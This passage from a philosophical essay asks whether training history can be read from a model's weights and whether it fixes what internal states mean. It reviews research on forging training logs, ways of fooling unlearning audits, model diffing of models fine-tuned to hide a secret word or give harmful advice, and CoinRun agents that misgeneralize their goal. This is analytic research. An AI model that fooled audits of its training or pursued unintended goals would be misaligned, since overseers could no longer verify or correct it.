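With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, this limit is 10% for minibatches of 1,000 examples and 0.1% for minibatches of 100,000. Two very large minibatches from the same source will therefore almost certainly both be within ε of μ, and so within 2ε of each other. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a forger who can choose the minibatch size and collect unlimited data can meet any tolerance above zero. For almost any dataset, some larger dataset containing it can be forged with data that shares no examples with it.

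They also tested forging on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They chose an image to remove, sampled many minibatches without it, and kept the one whose update came closest to the original. With minibatches of 1,000 images, the error was about 10⁻⁶. They conclude that neither the final weights nor the whole sequence of weights can establish what a model learned from. In their view, that is a fact about the training process, which an auditor therefore has to examine.

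This is a serious problem for anyone trying to prove that a company deleted a photograph. It matters less for content. The theorem assumes both datasets come from the same source, and the forgery works because large samples from one source are nearly interchangeable. A network's weights may not show which photographs of dogs it learned from, but no theory of content requires that information. Under Shea's theory, the relevant question is whether success with *dogs* drove the learning, and the forged log would contain dogs as well. A forgery that changed the content would have to replace the dogs with something else, and the theorem gives no reason to think this is possible.

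Some later results support the same conclusion. In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) used forged logs to help a model's owner deny having trained on a particular example. Their forged logs passed their checks for at least 98.8% of the images in a handwritten digit dataset and 87.8% of those in a dataset of small colour photographs. They couldn't forge logs for outliers, and they proved that doing so is impossible in linear models. Presumably an unusual example pushes the weights in a direction that no mixture of ordinary examples reproduces. So the easiest examples to replace are those whose replacement changes the history least.

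### How exact a forgery has to be

An auditor checks a forged log one step at a time, starting each check from the weights recorded in the log, so a small error at one step doesn't carry over to the next. If someone trained a network from scratch on the forged minibatches, the errors would carry over. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments confirming that small errors grow during training and produce noticeably different final models.

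Baluta and colleagues also found conditions under which no other set of samples could have produced the weights at a given step. These conditions are quick to check, and they held at every step the researchers sampled, including steps that earlier methods had classified as forgeable. The results differ because the earlier methods counted a close match as a forgery, while Baluta and colleagues require an exact match. They argue that computer arithmetic is deterministic, so a genuine log should reproduce the weights exactly.

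Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, think this is too strict. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. On graphics chips the order often changes between runs, so an honest trainer who repeats a step may get slightly different weights. The sensible tolerance is therefore the size of these errors, which Suliman and colleagues measured on four small networks. At ordinary precision, the errors never exceeded about 10⁻⁶. They disappeared when the researchers fixed the order of operations and used the same hardware.

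When Suliman and colleagues forged minibatches by replacing every example, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error at ordinary precision, and still about 100 times larger with the coarsest number format they tried. When they replaced only one example, the error ranged from nearly undetectable to almost 100,000 times too large. Examples that the model already handled well were the easiest to replace, because they barely affected the average gradient. Forging was harder early in training, when individual examples still had large gradients. An informed auditor would catch most of these forgeries, but an auditor who doesn't know which chip the trainer used has to allow a wider margin, which helps the forger.

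Suliman and colleagues then asked whether a perfect forgery is possible if the forger invents new examples. For a fully connected network (one in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer below) and a minibatch of one example with an ordinary label, they proved that it isn't, because the gradient identifies the example. Larger minibatches can have perfect forgeries. If each image has d pixels and the first hidden layer has h units, infinitely many altered minibatches give exactly the same gradient whenever

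d·b > h·(d + b)

The left side counts the pixel values the forger can change, and the right side counts the equations those changes must satisfy. With 32 images of 784 pixels and 8 hidden units, there are 25,088 values and 6,528 equations. The condition holds only if the first hidden layer has fewer units than there are images in the minibatch and fewer than there are pixels in each image, so it provides no guarantee for a wide network trained on small minibatches.

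The altered images must also have legal pixel values. A solution to the equations may include pixels darker than black, which an auditor would reject immediately. Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient way to find a legal solution, and they conjecture that the search is computationally infeasible even for simple models.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, approached the problem by asking how much of the space of possible data would work as a forgery. They define the forging set as all the data points whose gradients are within ε of the target gradient. Under mild assumptions, its volume shrinks at least as fast as

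ε^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of dimensions of the data and r is, roughly, the number of directions in which one can change a data point without much changing its gradient. If d is 10 and r is 2, a tolerance ten times stricter makes the limit 10,000 times smaller. Dixit and colleagues also show that a point drawn at random from any reasonably spread-out source is very unlikely to fall in the set.

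Dixit and colleagues' result is consistent with that of Thudi and colleagues, who fix the tolerance and let the minibatches grow, whereas Dixit and colleagues let the tolerance shrink. The result also doesn't rule out deliberate forgery. Dixit and colleagues construct a case where two arbitrarily distant data points have nearly the same gradient, and they prove that under favourable conditions swapping one for the other leaves the final model almost unchanged. They expect forged data to look odd, so statistical tests could expose it.

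Taken together, these results make it very unlikely that two laboratories would ever reach the same weights by accident from different data.

### Unforgeable is not the same as readable

The dispute was still open in late 2026. In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) treat forgeability as a fundamental limitation of any definition of unlearning that compares weights. They recommend guarantees about a model's outputs instead, such as a limit on how often it reveals private information. They describe the original and forged training runs as identical, but the theorem they cite, by Thudi and colleagues, shows only that the runs can be arbitrarily close.

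Others accept the need to check the process itself. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving that a computation was done properly without revealing the data behind it. This would establish the history, but from evidence that someone collected during training, not from the finished weights.

Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, showed that a company could fool tests based on outputs about 97% of the time without altering the model's internal representations. Their own test runs the original model and the supposedly unlearned one on the same inputs, and checks whether the activations have changed more for the data it was meant to forget than for similar data the company was allowed to keep. The test was right in 98.9% of cases where the request was to forget a whole category and 94.9% where it was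 to forget particular examples. But the auditor needs the original model, the data to be forgotten and a comparison set, and so must already know a good deal of the history.

An inspector who wants to read content from weights needs to work out what data produced them, and unforgeability doesn't guarantee that this is possible. In a talk about the 2023 work, Baluta described an unforgeable training step as collision-resistant, a term from cryptography. A collision-resistant hash function turns any file into a short code, and nobody can find two files with the same code. The code can confirm that a given file is the right one, but someone who has only the code generally can't reconstruct the file. Similarly, there might be only one dataset that could have produced a model's weights, and still no practical way to find out what it was.

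### When a model learned something

There is direct evidence that models retain some readable history. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) tested whether a language model's activations reveal when it learned about something. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small model that Meta had already trained, by training it further on questions and answers about 16,000 famous people. They replaced each name with a meaningless alias so that the model couldn't use what it already knew. They then divided the aliases into six groups and trained the model on one group after another.

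They then asked the model a new kind of question about each alias, such as what it stood for, and recorded the activations. The average activations for the six groups lay along a line, in the order of training. Probes could tell aliases in the first group from those in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for aliases the probes had not been trained on. Groups closer together in time were harder to separate. When the researchers trained the model on all six groups mixed together from the start, the probes did no better than chance, as we would expect if they were detecting training order.

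Krasheninnikov and colleagues checked whether the probes had picked up something simpler, such as the model being more confident about recent material. When they matched the early and late groups on 13 measures of activation size and confidence, the signal remained at most positions in the text. They don't know what produces it.

The trace is also ambiguous, because a group's position on the line reflects both how recently the model saw the material and how much it trained on it. Training on an earlier group again moved it to the "most recent" end, but training on a group for 15 passes instead of 5 also moved it in that direction. The researchers expect that a long stage followed by a very short one would appear in the wrong order.

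The trace also fades, but slowly. After 30 more passes through all six groups in random order, the probes still separated the first group from the last about 63% of the time (chance is 50%). Traces of individual training examples were much weaker. When every alias appeared in both stages, but with different questions, probes identified a particular question's stage only about 60% of the time. Mixed training removed that signal completely.

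These experiments used small models and artificial data, and the researchers had to know the true order to train their probes. An inspector who receives a finished model doesn't know that order, but may not need to. The line pointed in roughly the same direction in four separate fine-tuning runs with different data, and the direction between the last two groups was enough to put the earlier groups in order. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that someone could fine-tune a model, find the direction, and use it to learn the order of the model's original training. They didn't test this, but if it works, an inspector could recover some history from the weights without any record of it.

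### What narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

An inspector can know when a model learned something without knowing what the training was for. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) came closer to identifying that purpose in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They used model diffing, which compares a model's internals with those of an earlier or related version, to study 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for narrow purposes. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, six had learned to play a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats.

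Minder and colleagues ran each model and its earlier version on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens. They converted these averages into words that the model associated with them. They also added the averages to the model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. A model trained on false claims about baking then wrote about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

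To test whether this was informative, they gave the results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. With five chances to question the models, the agent identified the broad purpose for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models managed 39%, even with 50 chances. Both agents did worse on the details. The first scored at least 4 out of 5 for only 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the second. The gap is large, though the exact figures deserve some caution because another language model did the grading.

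The method depends on having the earlier version. A model's activations on a piece of web text reflect that text and everything the model has learned, and the fine-tuning contributes only a small part. Subtracting the earlier model's activations on the same text removes most of what the two have in common. When Minder and colleagues skipped the subtraction and converted the fine-tuned model's own average activations into words, they learned much less about the fine-tuning. The earlier version is part of the model's history, so the method uses one part of that history, along with the fine-tuned model, to recover another. The earlier version doesn't have to be the immediate predecessor, though. In a smaller test, the agent did about as well when it compared the fine-tuned model with the original model from before any chat training.

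Minder and colleagues think the traces are a kind of overfitting. Every fine-tuning document was about the same subject, so the model could reduce its error by keeping that subject constantly active. When they removed the difference from the activations, the three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two of them became better at predicting ordinary text. Adding ordinary text to the fine-tuning data weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the fine-tuning's purpose. The mixture also made some models learn the false facts less well.

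Ordinary chat training left little or no detectable trace. This seriously limits the method's use for settling questions about content, because the history that matters most to the philosophical dispute is the kind it detects worst. Williams's argument about "Warsaw" depends on whether a model has had feedback that rewarded truthful answers, and that feedback is part of a broad and varied stage of training.

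### Effects, causes and reasons

Even a clear trace may mislead an inspector about the training data. The cat-loving model had learned its preference only from sequences of numbers, a phenomenon known as subliminal learning. Model diffing produced words such as "cat" and "kitty", and the agent wrongly concluded that someone had fine-tuned the model on material about cats and pets. It still received full marks, because the test was to identify what the model had learned. A model's abilities can be similarly misleading. Alkhatib and colleagues got an image generator to draw SpongeBob SquarePants, although its carefully licensed training data contained no pictures of the character.

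This should worry supporters of Cappelen and Dever more than those who think the present state is enough to determine content. If content depends on a chain of use that runs back through the training data, an inspector who finds "cat" in the activations still has to discover whether that chain led to cats. The inspector would not have to do this if content depended only on what the state does now.

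A labeller's reasons are harder still to recover. Let R be the reasons, D the complete training record (the examples, labels, order, settings and random numbers), and W the final weights. The reasons can influence the weights only by influencing what goes into the record. Information theory then sets a limit:

I(R; W) ≤ I(R; D)

Here I(R; W) measures how much the weights reveal about the reasons, and I(R; D) measures how much the record reveals about them. Training can lose information about the reasons but can't add any. If two labellers with different aims would have produced exactly the same files, as with the wolves in the snow, nobody can tell the labellers apart by studying the weights.

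The reasons behind labels often affect the data. Someone labeling wolves rather than snow will eventually label a wolf on grass. Similarly, suppose one company tells its raters to reward true answers and another tells its raters to reward confident ones. If the true answer is always the more confident one, both companies will collect the same ratings. If raters have to choose between a hesitant true answer and a confident false one, the ratings will differ. That difference could affect the weights, and an inspector might be able to find it there.

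How much of this matters depends on the theory of content. If Pat's intentions decide what the credit score means, the weights can fail to settle its meaning however good interpretability becomes. On Dretske's theory, content depends on what a state carried information about when learning ended, which depends mostly on the data. Shea's theory is between these two, because the causes of the labels are part of what drove the learning, even when two different causes would have produced the same labels.

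### How to find out how much is recoverable

The existing experiments all give the inspector some help, such as labels for the order of training, an earlier version of the model, or the data in question. A better test would withhold all of these. Researchers could train many models from scratch with known histories, hand over only the final weights, and ask inspectors to choose between possible histories. The most useful test would compare models that behave almost identically but were rewarded for different things in training. The inspectors would have to do better than people who could only talk to the models, since otherwise they might be inferring the history from the behaviour. The training would also need to be broad, because narrow fine-tuning makes the task unrealistically easy.

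*Quantifying Information Disclosure During Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness* (2025) derives a score for each training example from the mathematics of the update rule, without assuming a particular type of model or method of attack. The score predicts how well various privacy attacks will succeed, and how minibatch size and learning rate affect them. If it also works for large language models, developers could estimate which examples have left a recoverable trace before anyone tries to recover them. But the score measures the exposure of individual examples, and an inspector who wants to know what a model's states mean needs to know what the examples had in common.

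If two realistic datasets about different subjects produced exactly the same weights, no one could tell from the weights alone which subject the model had learned from, even with better interpretability tools. Nobody has found such a pair, and the work on forging suggests that finding one would be extremely hard. For now, the only differences in history that we know cannot be recovered from the weights are differences in people's reasons, not in the data.

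## Whether history settles what internal evidence leaves open

An inspector who can't recover a model's history from its weights can still ask the developers for their training records. The records will help settle what the model's states mean only if a thorough inspection leaves that partly open. The clearest evidence on how much inspection leaves open comes from networks small enough to search almost completely.

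### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, a logical function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two layers of three units each between its inputs and its output. They listed every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, and ran each one with the rest of the network deleted. Eighty-five circuits computed XOR perfectly.

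They then tried to read each circuit as a set of logic gates, by deciding which activations of each unit count as 1 and which as 0. There is often more than one way to do this. Suppose a unit has these activations:

| Inputs | Activation | 1 if above 0.2 | 1 if above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The unit is an OR gate with the lower threshold and an AND gate with the higher one. The 85 circuits averaged 535.8 consistent readings each, or about 45,500 in total. Working in the other direction, the researchers also took two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for activations that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

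Larger networks had more readings. When Méloux and colleagues widened each layer from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they skipped the densest circuits to keep the search manageable. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of readings, but the reduction stopped at about four functions. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

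These totals exaggerate the ambiguity. If two circuits can each do the job alone, the network may just have a spare. It is more troubling that a single circuit can be read as either AND or OR, since those are different functions. But the next layer receives 0.4, rather than 0 or 1, and someone who reports the exact activations doesn't have to choose between them. The ambiguity comes from simplifying, which is necessary for any explanation a person can follow.

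### When the mapping does the work

Large networks often spread information across many units, so researchers need a way to find an algorithm's steps in them. In one short example text, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody, so the right continuation is "Juana". An algorithm could find this answer by noting the order of the names and choosing one accordingly. To test whether a model works like this, researchers replace part of its activations with the corresponding part from a text with the names in the other order, and check whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The score is the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

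Before each swap, they use a mathematical map to re-describe the activations, and afterwards they convert the result back. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which here amount to rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be anything reversible. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task, given four further assumptions:

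1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
2. No layer loses information about the input.
3. Every layer has some state that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

The result also held in experiments on networks that couldn't perform the task. A flexible map scored 100% on the names task with language models whose weights were still random. Those models had not yet learned anything, so the map must have supplied the algorithm. When the map was only a rotation, Sutter and colleagues came close to a perfect score only with the largest model they tested, and only when it was fully trained. The flexible map also did badly on texts containing names it hadn't been fitted to. Distrusting any map that works only on familiar examples therefore seems a practical defence, but Sutter and colleagues know of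 no principled rule for how complicated a map may be.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) allow that even a contrived map shows a network implementing an algorithm, because researchers can use the map to control the network. But they hold that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new cases. Suppose a child sees two shapes and two faces, and can tell whether the two pairs are alike, either both matching or both differing. If she does this by comparing the two relations, she should also be able to do it with arrows. A contrived map gives no reason to expect a network to handle new cases in this way.

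Geiger and colleagues add that predicting what a system will do after further training requires knowing how it learns. This is a reason to study its learning rule rather than its past. Two copies with the same weights, learning rule and new data will change in the same way, whatever happened to them before, as long as nothing else carries over, such as a running average of past corrections.

Their treatment of error is more helpful to the historical view. Suppose a network nearly follows a simple algorithm but gets one input wrong. It also exactly follows a more complicated algorithm that includes the wrong answer as a special case. We can call the answer a mistake only if we prefer the simpler, less accurate description. This is the disjunction problem again, and it can arise even if we understand every mechanism in the network.

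### Harding's criteria

One way to reduce the ambiguity is to demand more of a state before calling it a representation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions from the philosophical literature and turns them into tests. In one of her examples, a model trained to judge grammar rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. The suggestion makes sense only if some activations represent parts of speech. For that, she proposes:

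1. **Information.** The activations carry information about whether a word is a noun or a verb.
2. **Use.** The model uses that information to perform its task.
3. **Misrepresentation.** The activations could, at least in principle, get a word's part of speech wrong.

The information condition excludes states that carry no information about parts of speech. The use condition excludes states that correlate with parts of speech but don't affect the judgement, which probes often pick out. The third condition excludes readings on which the state is right by definition. For Harding, an activation is incorrect if it makes the later layers process "waltzes" as though it were a verb, which usually makes the model worse at its task.

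Properties that tend to occur together are still hard to separate. One popular way to test whether a model uses a property is to erase every direction in its activations from which a linear probe could read that property. But erasing information about whether a word is a noun may also erase information about, say, the word's position in the sentence. Williams and colleagues note Harding's argument that this technique can't distinguish the proposed content from such a confound.

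The task adds further ambiguity, because Harding defines it as a set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is, and the researcher supplies the measure. She connects this to Shea's task functions and acknowledges that a model's successive stages of training complicate the choice. The fur-and-snow classifier meets all three conditions whether its task is to find wolves or snow.

Some philosophers would drop the third condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it, objecting that defining representation relative to a task makes claims about representation less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls the condition redundant for beliefs, because the paper's other criteria already test whether they are accurate. But we can test a belief's accuracy only after we know which proposition the state stands for, which is what is in dispute.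 Once we know that the proposition is, say, that Paris is the capital of France, we can check whether it is true without knowing the model's task.

### Agreement between models, and better vehicles

If many models trained in different ways developed the same internal structure, that might seem to show what the structure represents. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", which holds that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared model of reality. They reported that image models and language models organise matching pictures and texts in increasingly similar ways.

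Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that much of this similarity was due to chance. Wide models have many activations per example, which raises some similarity scores even for unrelated models. Deep models have many layers, so a researcher who reports the best-matching pair of layers has more chances of a lucky match. To measure the effect, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the texts so that they no longer went with the right pictures, and recalculated the scores. They did this many times and took the level that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed, τ, as the new zero. For a measure with a maximum of 1, a raw score s becomes

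(s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

If τ is 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of an image model and a language model, using 1,024 pictures with matching texts. It reduced the correlation between a standard measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. A measure of whether the two models agree on each item's ten nearest neighbours kept its correlation of about 0.85. Two unrelated models would share about 1% of those neighbours by chance, however wide they were. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which things are close to which, but not on the overall layout.

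That is still a lot of agreement, but Landau and Keren argue that no amount would settle what the models represent, because the disjunction problem remains even when two models organise their inputs alike. If two classifiers trained on the same pictures of wolves in snow agreed perfectly, we would still not know whether labelling an empty snowfield "wolf" was a mistake.

The same is true of progress in finding vehicles. As Williams and colleagues recount, early work on image classifiers suggested that a single neuron might encode an attribute such as red or a vertical edge, but many researchers now look for directions that span many neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. Researchers couldn't match groups of its neurons to the steps of the expected algorithm, but they found the steps after rotating the activations.

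Geiger and colleagues also cite evidence that using linear maps to find such steps helps predict how models will handle unfamiliar versions of a task. This evidence is a reason to prefer linear maps to the contrived ones that Sutter and colleagues allowed, and it gives researchers a better idea of which items in a network carry content. But a direction whose only function is to respond to furry animals in snow is no easier to translate than a neuron with the same function.

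### Watching a network develop

Naomi Saphra makes the best-known case within interpretability for looking at a model's history. *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) is named for the habit of studying finished models and ignoring how they developed. She thinks this habit encourages plausible stories about what a structure is for.

*The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* discusses an African bird whose eggs have elaborate markings. Each bird has a different pattern, which helps it tell its own eggs from one that a cuckoo finch has added to the nest, though European scientists had assumed that the markings were camouflage. When nesting birds spread to islands without such parasites, the markings on their eggs fade over the generations. This history shows what the markings are for, which inspecting an egg couldn't do because its pattern could be for either camouflage or recognition.

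Her main example from AI concerns models that fill in missing words. Some of their components, called attention heads, link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Saphra and her colleagues compared 25 finished models that differed only in their random starting conditions. The strength of this grammatical structure did not correlate significantly with how well the models predicted words or scored on a grammar test. Someone who saw only the finished models might conclude that the structure was unimportant.

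The training runs suggested the opposite. About 20,000 steps in, the structure appeared abruptly and the prediction error dropped. The grammar scores jumped soon afterwards. When the researchers altered training to encourage the structure, both changes came earlier. When they suppressed the structure, it never appeared and the grammar scores stayed low.

This is strong evidence that the structure helps a model acquire grammar. However, the most convincing part came from changing the history in new training runs, which someone with only the old records could not do. The result also doesn't settle what the heads represent. A head that links verbs to their objects might represent that relation or something simpler that usually accompanies it, such as which nouns tend to follow which verbs.

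Saphra discusses an ambiguity of this sort in The Gradient. Models often give similar internal states to words that are close together in a sentence's grammatical structure. They may be tracking grammar, or only which words often occur together, like "football" and "match". She argues that development favours grammar in some models, because they learn short phrases first and then learn longer connections more easily when these build on familiar phrases. That is relevant evidence, though a model that tracks only which words occur together could also learn common pairs before rare ones.

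In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra said that without knowing a model's origins "you don't understand why anything works". She gave the example of image classifiers with neurons that respond strongly to a single category, such as cats. The classifier performs better if training prevents these neurons from forming, although researchers might suppose that it needs them. She also warned that switching off a neuron in a finished model can do damage for reasons largely unrelated to the neuron's apparent function, because it interacts with so many other parts of the model.

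Leftover structures like these are a problem for historical theories of content as well as for creationists. If a structure helped early in training and does nothing now, its past success shouldn't be enough to give it content. A historical theory must also require, as Shea's does, that the rest of the system uses the state. Saphra allows that some questions can be answered without a history. Researchers can establish from a finished model that a neuron responds to a certain property, much as people knew that eyes see before they knew about evolution. She is mainly interested in why a model came to work as it does, which is Dretske's question about structuring causes.

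### The same skull by two routes

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and gives its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every position. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and a program bred new networks from the ones that had drawn them. The researchers trained the other network in the conventional way to reproduce the finished skull.

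Each unit also has a value at every pixel, so the researchers could display it as a picture. The insides of the two networks looked completely different. The evolved network came close to having a separate part for each regularity in the image. In the trained network, the information behind a single regularity was split between several parts, which also affected unrelated features. When they varied individual weights, the evolved network was much better at producing meaningful variations on the skull.

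The comparison shows that two networks can behave identically on every input and still work differently inside. It also shows that how a network develops can greatly affect its internals. Kumar and colleagues don't claim that all conventional training has this result, and their networks are tiny. The routes also differed in several ways, including the goal and the method of changing the weights, so the comparison can't establish which difference mattered.

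It gives no direct support to the view that content depends on history. Direct support would require networks with the same weights and different pasts, but these have different weights. Anyone could see that they work differently by inspecting them, without knowing their history. Someone who believes that content depends only on the present state would also expect their states to differ in content.

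Inspection would miss one difference between the histories. The trained network had a target picture, so a wrongly coloured pixel was an error from the start. The evolved network had no target picture, and visitors just liked some images more than others. If both networks now drew the skull with the same small flaw, their histories would give us a reason to call it a mistake in the trained network but perhaps not in the evolved one. But that difference comes from what people were doing with the networks, and it would remain even if their internals were identical.

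### Flies and small dark moving things

Fodor argued in *A Theory of Content* (1990) that history couldn't remove the ambiguity either, because natural selection doesn't depend on how we describe what a frog eats. Suppose that in the ponds where frogs evolved, the flies and the small dark moving things were the same things. A frog that caught one also caught the other, so it left the same number of descendants under either description. "Selected for catching flies" and "selected for catching small dark moving things" would then fit the same history equally well.

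Defenders of teleosemantics usually reply that selection depends on causes, and that properties which occur together needn't have the same effects. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated this with a toy in which balls fall through holes that get smaller towards the bottom. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and they all happen to be green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them *for* being small, because their colour has no effect on whether they fit. Shea applies the same reasoning to the frog's prey, which is both black and nutritious.

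The reply is right about the green balls, but it doesn't identify a single content for the frog's signal. Darkness and movement also played a causal role, since they set off the cells in the frog's eye. Millikan thinks the signal means food, because that is what the rest of the animal needs from it, while Neander thinks it means something small, dark and moving, because the visual system was selected for responding to that. They can agree on every event in the history of frogs and still disagree about the content, because they disagree about which part of the causal history matters.

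A teleosemanticist could also accept that a frog's states are less precise in meaning than English words. This is reasonable only insofar as history still rules out many possible meanings, such as asteroids whose distances happen to match the frog's brain activity. But a teleosemanticist who accepts this concedes that history reduces ambiguity without removing it.

Machine learning researchers have one advantage over biologists here, because they can repeat the training with the two properties separated. They can also calculate which properties changed the weights. In the fur-and-snow classifier's first lesson, a picture containing both features raised each weight by 0.5, so fur and snow had equal causal effects inside the network. But if the labeller was marking wolves, only the wolf caused the *label*. Sober's test therefore gives different answers depending on whether we start from the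 picture or the labeller.

### When a training record would help

The examples in a training record can separate two properties only if some example has one property without the other. Suppose the classifier was trained on one picture of a wolf in snow, which left both weights at 0.5. It is then trained on an empty snowfield labeled "no". Its score for the snowfield is 0.62, so with a learning rate of 1 the snow weight falls by 0.62, to −0.12. The classifier now gives 0.62 to fur alone and 0.47 to snow alone, and outputs "yes" only for the fur.

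The record now supports "wolf" over "snow", but so do the weights. This will often happen, because an example that separates two properties also tends to push the weights towards one of them. In such cases, history is convenient evidence of something that a good enough inspection would find anyway. It could still be very useful for a large model, where a few hundred exceptions among millions of examples might affect the weights in a way that nobody knows how to read.

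The training record sometimes contains information that the weights don't. The classifier could have reached weights of 0.5 and 0.5 from separate pictures of fur and of snow, or from one picture of a wolf in snow. In the first case, the record shows that answering "yes" to an empty snowfield agrees with the training. In the second, the record doesn't settle whether it does.

To show that history reduces ambiguity in a real model, researchers would need several kinds of evidence:

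1. At least two readings of a state fit the results of probing it, changing it and testing the model on new inputs.
2. The training record includes cases where the readings disagree, and the feedback consistently favoured one of them.
3. Those cases helped to produce the state. Researchers could check this by retraining without them, using several random starting points so that they don't mistake ordinary variation for an effect.
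4. The favoured reading does some further work, such as predicting failures that the developers hadn't yet found.

The last requirement needs a fair comparison. One team could receive the model and its training record, while another receives only the model and runs extra tests for as long as the first team studies the record. Both teams would then predict the model's answers to unfamiliar inputs. If the team with the record predicted better, that would show that the model's history is useful evidence.

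It would not follow that history is part of what *makes* the state mean what it does, since perfect knowledge of the weights would have given the same predictions. The case for that stronger claim depends on examples like the two routes to 0.5 and 0.5, where the answers are identical and only their correctness is in question. A supporter would have to show that the classifier's history should determine which answers are correct there, even if its current users want something else from it.

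## What a model was trained for and what it pursues

It hardly matters whether a classifier that only labels pictures is mistaken when it answers "yes" to an empty snowfield, but the same dispute has larger consequences when a network acts. Suppose an agent was rewarded in training for one outcome but skilfully brings about another after its release. It may still have the goal that its training rewarded and be failing, or it may have a different goal and be succeeding. These descriptions lead to different predictions and different ways of fixing the agent, and researchers have built small agents that fit both descriptions.

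### Running past the coin

CoinRun is a video game for testing reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from a numerical score called reward. The character starts at the far left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles. Only touching a coin earns reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, describes the goal as to "collect the single coin that lies at the end of the level". Touching the coin and reaching the end therefore always happened together.

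In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to reach a coin in 100,000 video game levels. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers tested the agents on levels with the coin in random places, the agents still dodged obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent in a new setting keeps its skills but appears to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the experiment to explain how a model can acquire a goal that nobody intended.

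Running to the end fits at least two goals, going right and reaching the wall. To tell them apart, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and kept going every time, which suggests that its goal was to go right. But the network also has a critic, which estimates how much reward is coming and guides the training of the policy, the part that chooses moves. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. In a typical run through the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent got there. So the same training had produced a policy that went right and a critic that assigned a high value to reaching the wall.

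The coin had a little influence. The trained agents missed it somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see coins, which would still bump into some of them. *CoinRun* (2023) compared a trained agent with a simple program that only moves or jumps to the right. The trained agent did 3.63% better, which could be because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

Small changes to the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In the experiments by Langosco and colleagues, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels was enough. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level went on to collect coins anywhere in a level.

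### What the agent wanted

Theories of content disagree about the agent that runs past the coin:

| What fixes the agent's goal | What the agent wanted | Running past a coin |
|---|---|---|
| The designer's purpose | The coin | Failure |
| Present dispositions | To go right | Success |
| Reinforcement, judged by what caused the reward | The coin | Failure |
| Reinforcement, judged by what changed the weights | Unsettled | Unsettled |

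The designers' purpose is a poor guide to what the agent will do. Someone told that the agent wants coins would expect it to stop for one halfway along a level, and would usually be wrong. It is also unclear which purpose counts. Langosco's team set up the training to show that an agent could learn the wrong goal, so the agent that ran past the coin did what they hoped. A theory of this kind should therefore appeal to the task the designers set, not to everything they wanted from the experiment.

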